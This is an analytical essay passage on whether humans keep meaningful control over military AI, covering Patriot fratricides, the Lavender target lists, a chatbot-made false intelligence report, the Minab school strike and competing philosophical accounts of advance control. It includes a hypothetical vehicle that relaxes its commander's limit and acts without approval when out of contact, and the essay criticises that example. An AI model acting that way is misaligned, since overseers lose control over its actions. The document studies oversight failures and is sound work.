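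On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer told the crew to bring their launchers to "ready", but did not tell anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The equipment worked as designed, but the order led to a launch the officer had not intended, so the means of control failed as well as the information.

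The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that the conditions were unusual. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If each sortie had passed one battery and the computer had misclassified one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile, crews would have seen 41 false missiles and nine real ones. More than four in five alarms would have been false, even though the computer classified about 99.9 per cent of aircraft correctly. The real error rate was probably much lower, but a crew that trusts the system because it is nearly always right can easily overlook how likely an alarm is to be false. The board criticised the system's largely automatic operation and recommended that operators be more involved.

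### Four failures in air defence

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems, a kind of weapon that at least 89 armed forces use. They also studied four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft: Patriot; the system on the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988; the Buk missile system that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014; and the Iranian battery that shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020.

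Bode and Watts argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling these weapons to passively supervising them. The jobs left to people were "minimal but impossibly complex", much as Bainbridge had found in industrial plants. Bode and Watts think control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting it. The operators who attacked the Tornado fell short on all of these counts. Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary, but doubt that it would be enough.

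Their more original claim is that armed forces come to regard a shrinking role for the operator as normal. Each reduction seems acceptable because the previous one did, and no government ever has to defend the overall result. Diplomats may then negotiate a demanding standard of human control while armed forces establish a much weaker one in everyday practice. The whole profession's standard drifts towards what it already does, much as the drone supervisor's goal drifts towards whatever the drone does.

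Bode and Watts picked failures, so their study can't show how often operators of these systems lose control. Crews who rightly held their fire leave much less of a record. The four cases also differ. Iran's own investigators reported that the crew near Tehran had moved their unit without realigning it, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator couldn't reach the command centre and fired without the required permission. In this case, people introduced the error and then skipped a check that might have exposed it. Outsiders still don't know what the missile crew saw on their screen before Flight 17 was shot down, so that case is weak evidence about automation.

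### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known claims about supervisors approving a machine's targets by reflex come from the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*. In April 2024 its journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human". *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the article's claims that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

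One person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A proper check took 20 minutes in the earlier example of the five analysts, and at that rate the same list would take more than 12,000 hours.

The officers said they used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check relied on an independent standard, because they knew the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But it couldn't reveal that the software had marked the wrong man. If the officers' account is right, the main failure was a lack of time. They could have looked at the raw intelligence, but nobody required them to and the pace discouraged it.

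It is less clear that their commanders had lost control. According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after people had checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If so, commanders knew roughly how often the software was wrong and used it anyway. The officers also said that commanders allowed attacks on junior fighters that would kill 15 or 20 civilians, which the software did not require. Commanders who knowingly accept one error in ten should answer for that decision, even though a reviewer with 20 seconds has almost no control over an individual attack.

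The 10 per cent figure may be too low. One source told Abraham that the engineers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the examples used to train the software. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted such workers as correct targets and missed these errors.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, since an army can require careful review and still go through its lists too quickly to allow it. But Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the army has not published records of how long reviews took or how many targets analysts rejected. The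 experiment that found no automation bias among Israeli personnel is also some reason for caution, despite its limits.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, US military officials received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article published in September and based on anonymous sources. By the time anyone noticed the error, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war".

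An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises the CNN article. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to put the finding into the standard format for official intelligence reports, and circulated it.

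The second use may have done as much damage as the first. Officers who read such reports can't repeat the analysis themselves, so they judge its reliability partly by signs that someone has done the work properly, such as a familiar format. Once software can produce that format in seconds, the format is little evidence of the work behind it. As far as CNN's account shows, these readers also didn't know that anyone had used software, so they could hardly be sceptical of it or supervise it.

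Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it, and discovered the chatbot's mistake. They had time to check, the authority to stop the boarding, and some evidence that didn't depend on the chatbot's answer. They therefore kept control despite the faulty information, though only just. Keating points out that nobody has explained how they found the error. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

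Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That seems a little too confident, because the analyst may have been careless. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

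Officials probably checked this report again partly because it concerned a single ship, and boarding that ship could have started a conflict with China. They might not have rechecked a report of the same quality about one building on a list of a thousand.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles. American officials have confirmed to several news outlets that US forces were involved.

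The mistake began with American databases that still listed the school as a military facility, years after it had been walled off from the neighbouring naval base and given its own entrance. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

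Most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps staff plan strikes, took in the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

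Bloomberg also reported, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline goes well beyond the evidence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on the software for a check that Palantir had never promised.

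Reports differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude was involved in choosing the school.

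It also isn't clear how long anyone spent on the site. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Reviewing a target could have taken longer than 86 seconds, since many people worked in parallel and could do some of the work beforehand. Commanders could have asked for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether they did. Bloomberg found that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan.

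Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources blamed people for the strike. It adds that reviewers who had the outdated information and did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. This is close to a pure example of the argument about the standard, since both the recommendation and the reviewer's idea of what the building was would have come from the same old record. Independent evidence was available, including the newer photographs and public information about the school, but it apparently did not reach the people who needed it in time.

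However, the shared mistake came from a database that people maintain largely by hand, not from anything Maven had taught its users. Armed forces made the same kind of mistake long before they had such software. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA marked a Yugoslav arms agency in the wrong place on the map. Planners checked the site against databases of places they must not hit, but those still listed the embassy at its old address. So nobody can assume that the school would have survived if officers had drawn up the list by hand. Slower work might have given someone time to notice the error, or the old record might still have misled them.

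Better image recognition would not have been enough either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. Given that gap, people can usefully correct the machine's reading of a photograph. But in Minab the problem was that the system and its users were working from an old description of the right building.

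Central Command has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Such a feature could have revealed the school if it compared the old record with a current public map, but not if it only compared copies of that record.

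### Three cases that complicate the argument

The most famous supervisor to overrule a machine is Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. Satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov had only minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds turned out to have triggered the warnings.

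In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed any missiles. The first reason came from his general understanding of nuclear war, which the satellites could not have supplied or corrupted. His case therefore shows how a supervisor can keep control with very little time, as long as he has a standard independent of the machine.

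Petrov was also lucky, and said he had not been certain. A small first strike on the Soviet leadership was unlikely but possible, and radar could not have detected the missiles until later in their flight. He thought his civilian education had mattered, because colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on as the rules required. If so, the Soviet Union kept control that night partly because Petrov happened to be on shift.

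On USS *Vincennes*, by contrast, the crew made the mistake although the machine was broadly right. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. The missiles killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

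The Navy's investigation blamed stress and an expectation of attack, which had led crew members to interpret what they saw as the attack they feared. The displays contributed, because operators had to read the aircraft's altitude from a small screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether it was climbing. Later analysts have suggested that somebody may also have read out the wrong plane's altitude, because the system changed the airliner's track number and gave the old one to a different aircraft, which was descending. In either case, correct information about the airliner was on board, but the crew did not relay it correctly from the screen to the captain, and a supervisor who trusted the machine more would have done better.

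The collision near Überlingen on 1 July 2002 is even stronger evidence against the view that an independent source is always a safeguard. It killed all 71 people on a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The investigators found that, 43 seconds before the impact, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the cargo plane's system told its pilots to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

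The controller was working alone at two workstations and could not see what the onboard systems had advised. The main telephone system and a visual collision warning were out of service for maintenance. Like Petrov, the Russian crew had an independent source that contradicted the machine, but this time the source, the controller, was wrong. The rules did not make it clear enough whether the crew should obey the controller or the onboard system.

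Disagreement alone is a poor reason to overrule a good machine. Suppose a machine is wrong in 1 yes-or-no decision in 1,000, a supervisor is wrong in 1 in 20, and their errors are independent. In 100,000 decisions, they would disagree about 5,090 times, and the machine would be right in about 4,995 of those cases, or 98 per cent. The supervisor would be right in the other 95, so a disagreement should still lead the supervisor to look for more evidence if there is time, as the officials did with the Chinese ship. The pilots over Überlingen had no time for that, so they needed a rule settled in advance.

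### Was control weakened or lost?

In several cases the person closest to the attack had little or no control over it, while someone else could still change the next one:

| Case | What mainly failed | Control over that attack | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Information and standard | Weakened, since the crew could have waited | The army could change its rules and training |
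| F/A-18, 2003 | Information and lever | Lost once the launchers were ready | The army could turn off automatic fire |
| Gaza, on the officers' account | Time | Almost none for the reviewer | Commanders could slow the process or stop using the list |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Information | Kept, at the last moment | Officials could trace the error |
| Minab, 2026 | Information and standard | None for a reviewer who had only the old record | Central Command changed its procedures |
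| *Vincennes*, 1988 | People's reading of the information | Weakened, since the correct data was on board | The navy could change displays and training |

None of these cases is a complete and lasting loss of control over a military machine. People could still recognise the mistake afterwards and change something, even when it was far too late to save those killed. The cases better support the narrower conclusion that a person's approval can be a very weak safeguard in a particular attack, for quite different reasons. More time might have saved the Tornado, but it could have helped in Minab only if someone had used it to check sources other than the record.

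The cases are also a biased sample. People learned of these mistakes because a missile hit an airliner, an allied aircraft or a school full of children, or because officials happened to check a report. When software wrongly labels a man as a fighter and he dies in a ruined house, nothing comparable may reveal the error. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a person or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". If a supervisor had fully adopted a machine's standard, neither would report a problem, so this kind of failure would be the least likely to become a famous case. Its absence from the record is therefore not reassuring, but this is not evidence that such a failure has happened.

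To find out whether humans are losing control, researchers would need to know how many recommendations supervisors reviewed, how long they took, how many they rejected, and how often independent checks found mistakes in the targets they approved. Neither Israel nor the United States has published these figures for its current targeting software. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab might provide some of them for a single strike, but the Pentagon had not released the findings nine months after the attack.

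## Can control be fixed before the machine is deployed?

In most of these cases, someone was supposed to catch the machine's mistake before anyone died. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) thinks people often look for control at the wrong moment. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can watch or recall, provided they set suitable limits on its targets, area, time and conditions of use before deploying it. This is called advance control.

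If he is right, it matters much less whether a supervisor is bored, hurried or badly trained. Even if the supervisor can't correct the machine, someone else may still control it by having settled the important questions a week earlier.

### The thermostat

Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F (22°C) controls the temperature, even though the thermostat then runs the heating and cooling without anyone's approval. Wood imagines a harder case, in which a smart thermostat uses machine learning to get better at sensing how warm its owner feels. The owner can change the setting only early in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which puts a visiting colleague with a medical condition at risk of falling ill. Wood concludes that the thermostat was under control all day and that its owner forgot about the colleague.

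This is a good answer to anyone who thinks control means being able to intervene at every moment. Wood points out that requiring direct control over "individual attacks" would rule out missile defences that few people object to. It could even rule out ordinary weapons that scatter explosives over an area, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions where each piece will land.

But a thermostat is an unusually easy machine to control. Anyone in the room can feel whether it is too cold, so the owner can check the thermostat without relying on it. A mistake usually means a few uncomfortable hours, and the owner can fix the setting the next morning. Someone who launches a weapon may never find out what it hit, and can't undo the damage.

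### Limits on the weapon, the place and the target

Some of the limits Wood describes are physical. A drone with a single grenade can't bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders can also choose the place and time of an attack and set the target parameters, such as which sensors must give matching results, how high the software's confidence score must be, and which markings rule a target out.

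His main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets using radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander could wait for better sensors, keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it only at night, when tanks are still operating but farmers are asleep.

For example, suppose that 20 tanks and 5 bulldozers move around an area by day, so that one in five of the vehicles the weapon might attack is a bulldozer. If the tanks also move at night, but a single bulldozer is out only one night in ten, the average share at night is about 1 in 200. The weapon is no better at recognising bulldozers, but the commander, who knows when farmers sleep, has made it far safer by using it only at night.

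*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no single test score can show how reliable a weapon is. Anti-radiation missiles, for example, generally home in on the strongest radio source they detect and can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires one where civilians are also transmitting, it may "predictably misbehave", and the fault lies with the user. The article therefore proposes that armies assess whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task, place and user.

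Predictability alone is not enough. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even landmines count as autonomous under the standard definition. Few weapons are simpler or easier to predict, yet a mine can kill a farmer decades after a war because the people who laid it limited where it would explode but not how long it would stay active.

### The frigate commander

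In the Ethics and Armed Forces interview, Wolfgang Koch gave the example of a frigate attacked by missiles that fly just above the waves. Its defences, like the Phalanx gun, have to run automatically. But the commander switches this mode on deliberately, and wouldn't do so when arriving at Kiel Week, a maritime festival in northern Germany, because the commander knows without any software that the harbour will be full of boats.

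Koch adds that somebody also has to set the system's parameters, so people make some of the decisions much earlier, in mission planning, programming and research. He is right that responsibility always lies with people, but the commander who switches the system on may know little about those earlier choices. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 relied on criteria for anti-radiation missiles that other people had set far too broadly, so control exercised in advance helped to cause the mistake.

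In the same interview, Ansgar Rieks is less comfortable with giving up control. He says it makes no operational sense to send something he can't control into a changing battle, even for seconds or minutes. This seems too strict, since nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight. But a shell lands within a minute or two, so a commander gives up less by firing one than by launching a weapon that flies for hours with no chance to intervene.

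### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which users offload it. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon to do so, the weapon extends the soldier's will. It still does so if it hits a bulldozer, as long as the soldier knew the risk and took precautions. Wood compares this to throwing a grenade into a building where enemies are firing and civilians might also be inside. The user must also be competent, meaning they know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do.

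Decision-support systems are his main example of offloading. Officers see the software's recommendation before forming a view, and it then shapes how they think about the case. Those who come to trust the software more than themselves may defer to it. At that point, he writes, they are "cogs in a machine", even though they formally make every decision. Decision-support software could therefore weaken human control more than an autonomous weapon would, even though it can't fire anything.

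The difference between extending and offloading looks more like one of degree, though Wood calls it a difference in kind. An officer who tells the software to list only rocket launchers in one valley today has decided a great deal before seeing any recommendation, far more than a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon with whatever target settings the manufacturer suggests. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep officers from offloading their will to the software, which also suggests that the type of system doesn't by itself determine whether they do.

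### Good faith, and machines that keep learning

Wood assumes that states and companies act in good faith, or at least try to follow the law. Otherwise, he argues, no rules would matter and studying control would be pointless. No account of control will stop a government that wants to kill civilians, but many cases fall between good and bad faith. A commander under pressure might extend a weapon's operating area by a few kilometres one week and its flying time by an hour the next, with a sincere reason each time.

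People can also act in good faith without the knowledge they need. The analyst who learned to recognise targets from the software's past mistakes is sincere, and so is a commander who sets careful limits based on a misleading test.

Wood also excludes systems that go on learning after deployment. Lundgren and Wood explain that such systems could change their own behaviour, so they almost certainly can't pass the tests that weapons need before use. The exclusion is sensible, but it makes the reply narrower than the thermostat example suggests, because a thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels seems to be one of these systems. An army that retrains its software every month has a milder version of the same problem, since it ran last month's tests on a different program.

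### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a rival account in which a system must meet two conditions.

The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. If a commander would not attack a building with children inside, the system must correctly detect whether there are children inside and act accordingly. It must also be true that the system would have behaved properly if the facts had been different, so a good outcome in one attack isn't enough.

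The second is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who can't drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

Wood objects to the tracking condition. A thermostat doesn't respond to anyone's moral reasons, yet its owner controls it. International law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons either. Wood also argues that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air still controls the rifle, but uses that control in a criminally negligent way.

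The objection works if tracking means that the machine itself must recognise moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest this when they complain that autonomous weapons can't follow the reasoning that international law requires. But they also count the operators as part of the system, and say that the machine doesn't need a general capacity for moral understanding. On that broader reading, a commander who keeps a weapon away from farmland for the farmers' sake has already made its behaviour respond to a moral reason.

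But limits set in advance can't respond to a reason that arises after launch. If a boat full of refugees drifts into the area, the weapon will carry on, while a supervisor with a working stop button might save them. Advance control makes such cases rare but doesn't deal with them when they happen. Whether this is good enough depends on how rare they are, which tracking and tracing alone don't determine.

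The two sides partly agree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone can control a weapon from far away and long in advance, and their tracing condition resembles Wood's demand for competent users. But they doubt that following existing procedures alone makes commanders competent enough. They cite former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider, which includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether civilians may be nearby, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

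They also describe how control can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take them into account, while the commanders know they are responsible but don't know the limits. Nobody then meets the tracing condition.

### From control to command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing meaningful human control with "mission command", which armies already use for people. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and within what bounds, and lets them work out how. Under the proposal, commanders would treat capable machines similarly. The paper argues that constant supervision gives up the machine's speed and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

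One fictional example is a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, with estimates of the time and risk for each. The commander picks the second and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour when a later message arrives.

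Most people would want the vehicle to do that. But it is a much less reassuring model for weapons, and Hepworth and colleagues intend their concept to cover all military AI. Wood's limits are supposed to hold when nobody can reach the machine, whereas the machine in the story relaxes a limit because nobody can reach it, based on its own interpretation of what the commander wanted. A weapon that did the same could leave its permitted area when the commander could not object.

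The commander also chooses between routes that the vehicle proposed, using risk estimates that the vehicle calculated. Hepworth and colleagues say that commanders must understand what the machine can and can't do before giving it a mission. In the story, the army trained, tested and certified the system in the months before. The commander's control therefore depends heavily on how good those tests were.

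The term "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier paper, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt. The paper proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would rehearse a mission in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. The simulation would slow down fast machines and speed up slow ones so that people could follow them. The commanders would then sign a directive setting out what the machine may do and under what conditions.

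Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the medical model. There is plenty of evidence that patients' directives often don't lead to the results that matter, because real illnesses are more complicated than anyone imagined when writing the directive. Machines may be easier to plan for, since people can restrict what they do and their goals won't change. But in war, an enemy is trying to create situations that the directive doesn't cover.

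### Two weapons compared

All these accounts require somebody to know enough before the machine is deployed. As *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) puts it, operators must know that a system is "reliable and contextually appropriate". How hard that is to know depends a great deal on the system.

A navy might send a loitering weapon, which circles until it finds a target, to look for one type of warship for an hour over 25 square kilometres of sea that are normally empty. By comparison, software might propose 50 people or buildings a day as targets across a city for 180 days, and an officer would have to approve each one.

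Suppose shipping records and patrols show that an unexpected vessel enters the first weapon's area about once every 50 hours. The chance that one enters during the mission is about 2 per cent. If the weapon would mistake one such vessel in ten for its target, about 1 launch in 500 will lead to a wrongful attack. The software in the city will make 9,000 proposals, and at the same error rate 900 of them would be wrong.

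| | Loitering weapon at sea, 1 hour | Target software in a city, 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| What the commander must know | Who sails there, how far the weapon can fly, whether it stays in its area | Who belongs to the armed group, who is in each building, how often the software is wrong |
| Where this knowledge comes from | Shipping records, patrols, test flights | Intelligence that the software may also use, test cases, past strikes |
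| Result if 10 per cent of identifications are wrong | 1 wrongful attack in 500 launches | 900 wrong proposals |
| Result if 40 per cent are wrong | 1 in 125 | 3,600 wrong proposals |

The lower rows matter most when the tests were misleading. Even if the weapon at sea attacked every vessel it saw, it would attack an unexpected one on only about 1 launch in 50. The limits on area and time cap the harm, and the commander can calculate that cap without relying on the weapon to recognise anything. In the city there is no useful cap, so the commander depends almost entirely on knowing the software's error rate.

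*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a way to score what a state knows when it authorises a cyber weapon, and part of it fits these two cases well. A weapon gets full marks for predictability if the state can list its targets in advance, and none if the choice of targets is opaque. The navy can list its targets, which are all one type of ship. An army can't do this for the city, because it uses the software to find the targets. The proposal also requires more control as targets become more civilian in character, so the city case would need a higher score than the navy case but would get a lower one.

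The navy probably has more control over its weapon at sea than the officer in the city has over the software, even though the officer can reject any proposal and nobody may be able to stop the weapon. The navy relies on the machine for very little of what it needs to know. The size of the task matters more here than who triggers the strike. A loitering weapon that hunted people in the same city for 180 days would be harder to control than the software, and software that only proposed warships in an empty sea would be easy to check.

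### When the problem of the standard returns

Commanders can check some limits without relying on the machine's judgement, such as how much fuel a drone carries and how large its warhead is. A boundary on a map is slightly less secure, because a drone that navigates by satellite may leave its area if the enemy jams or fakes the signal. A confidence threshold is much weaker, because the software itself produces the confidence figure. In Devitt's example, a sensor reports 95 per cent confidence that an object is an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, and the object could still be an enemy's cardboard decoy.

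A commander can learn from tests how far to trust the percentage, but only if the test cases differ enough from the training cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. The program would have done extremely well on more photographs from the same collection. An army that tests targeting software on cases from the same intelligence files it used for training could be misled in the same way.

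Simulations carry a similar risk. If engineers build a simulated city where militants behave according to the assumptions built into the software, and those assumptions are wrong, a commander who trains there may write a thorough directive based on the same mistake.

Armies can reduce these risks by running trials in which a team that knows the right answers tries to fool the system. They can also divide a long deployment into short ones. For example, six months in a city could become 180 one-day missions, with new limits each morning. But this helps only if somebody finds out each evening, from a source other than the software, which targets were wrong, because otherwise the commander will repeat the same mistake when setting the next day's limits.

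### Where the reply succeeds

Wood's reply succeeds for weapons with a narrow task, a short life and surroundings that people understand without the machine's help. It covers a ship's missile defences on the open sea, the weapon in the empty square of ocean, and an anti-tank weapon on a battlefield that civilians have left. Here a supervisor on duty may be unable to correct anything, but the armed force still has control because its commanders decided what could happen and had good grounds for doing so.

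The reply doesn't work for machines that keep learning in the field, which Wood excludes, or for machines that may reinterpret their limits when communications fail. It is also weak for software that searches a city's population for members of an armed group over many months. A commander could still forbid strikes on homes, or restrict the software to rocket launchers that a person can recognise in a photograph. Such rules would restore some control, but mostly by having the software do less than the army wanted.

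## What follows for the technocratic paradigm if control can be lost?

An army that makes its software do less gives up some speed and some targets. Some people who build military AI think it may also give up a chance to fight more ethically. They think better technology is the way to fix weak control, and that a critic who persuades an army to use less technology could get more civilians killed.

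### Ethics through technology

In the Ethics and Armed Forces interview, Ansgar Rieks says his main focus is "ethics through technology". An air force that identifies its targets more precisely and hits them more accurately can keep to ethical criteria better than earlier air forces could. Wolfgang Koch goes further and says anyone who does without superior technologies gives up the ability to act responsibly.

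This is partly true, since a crew whose bombs land anywhere within a mile of a factory can't choose to spare the house next door. Technology can also prevent harm against its user's will. Rieks mentions the man who drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016. He wanted to carry on, but the truck stopped after the collision.

But armies that can spare people don't necessarily do so, as Koch acknowledges. He says he long believed that modern algorithms would clear the fog of war and let armies reach their goals with surgical precision. Then he watched the war in Ukraine, where "the transparent battlefield" turned out to be lethal because both sides used what they could now see to kill each other. Koch takes this as a reason to design the technology responsibly. It also suggests that superior technology does not by itself make a war more humane.

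The case also rests on speed. According to the abstract of *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (2022), democracies must be able "to fight at machine speed" if necessary. Koch has also written that people can control the aerospace and electronic systems of modern war only through algorithms. Rieks therefore rejects the common argument that AI should be banned because people can't keep up with it and must stay in the loop. He thinks people can stay in the loop only with the help of AI. He says that if his side banned it and the enemy didn't, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely but would lose every conflict.

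Rieks imagines AI running through a decision cycle in eight minutes instead of eight hours. If a commander then spent an hour thinking about the result, the cycle would take 68 minutes. That is still seven times as fast as before, and the commander may have had more time to think than under the old system. But that hour becomes dangerous if the enemy's cycle also takes eight minutes. Koch is right that superiority would help, but only one of two opposing armies can have it. AI therefore preserves time for deliberation only while one side has a lead and is willing to use some of it for thinking.

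### Heller's imaginary soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear.

Heller describes an experiment in which trained air-defence officers watched incoming aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios and judged how threatening each one was. They neglected how common each kind of aircraft was, took too little account of unreliable sources, and remembered more of the information that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Heller concludes that armies can't train these biases away. He also thinks compassion doesn't help much, because a soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter sees no reason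 for compassion. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Heller also argues that autonomous weapons don't decide to kill, because they carry out targeting rules that people chose earlier. He wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. People would first select a lawful target or class of targets, and then make sure that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They would do both before the battle, when they have time to reason slowly. This is a form of advance control, but Heller defends it mainly by arguing that people think badly in combat.

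Accepting that supervisors get bored, run out of time and defer to machines means accepting half of Heller's argument. The other half is that machines will do better. In 2023 he said it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons complied with the laws of war better than soldiers, but in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025), he says this prediction could turn out to be wrong.

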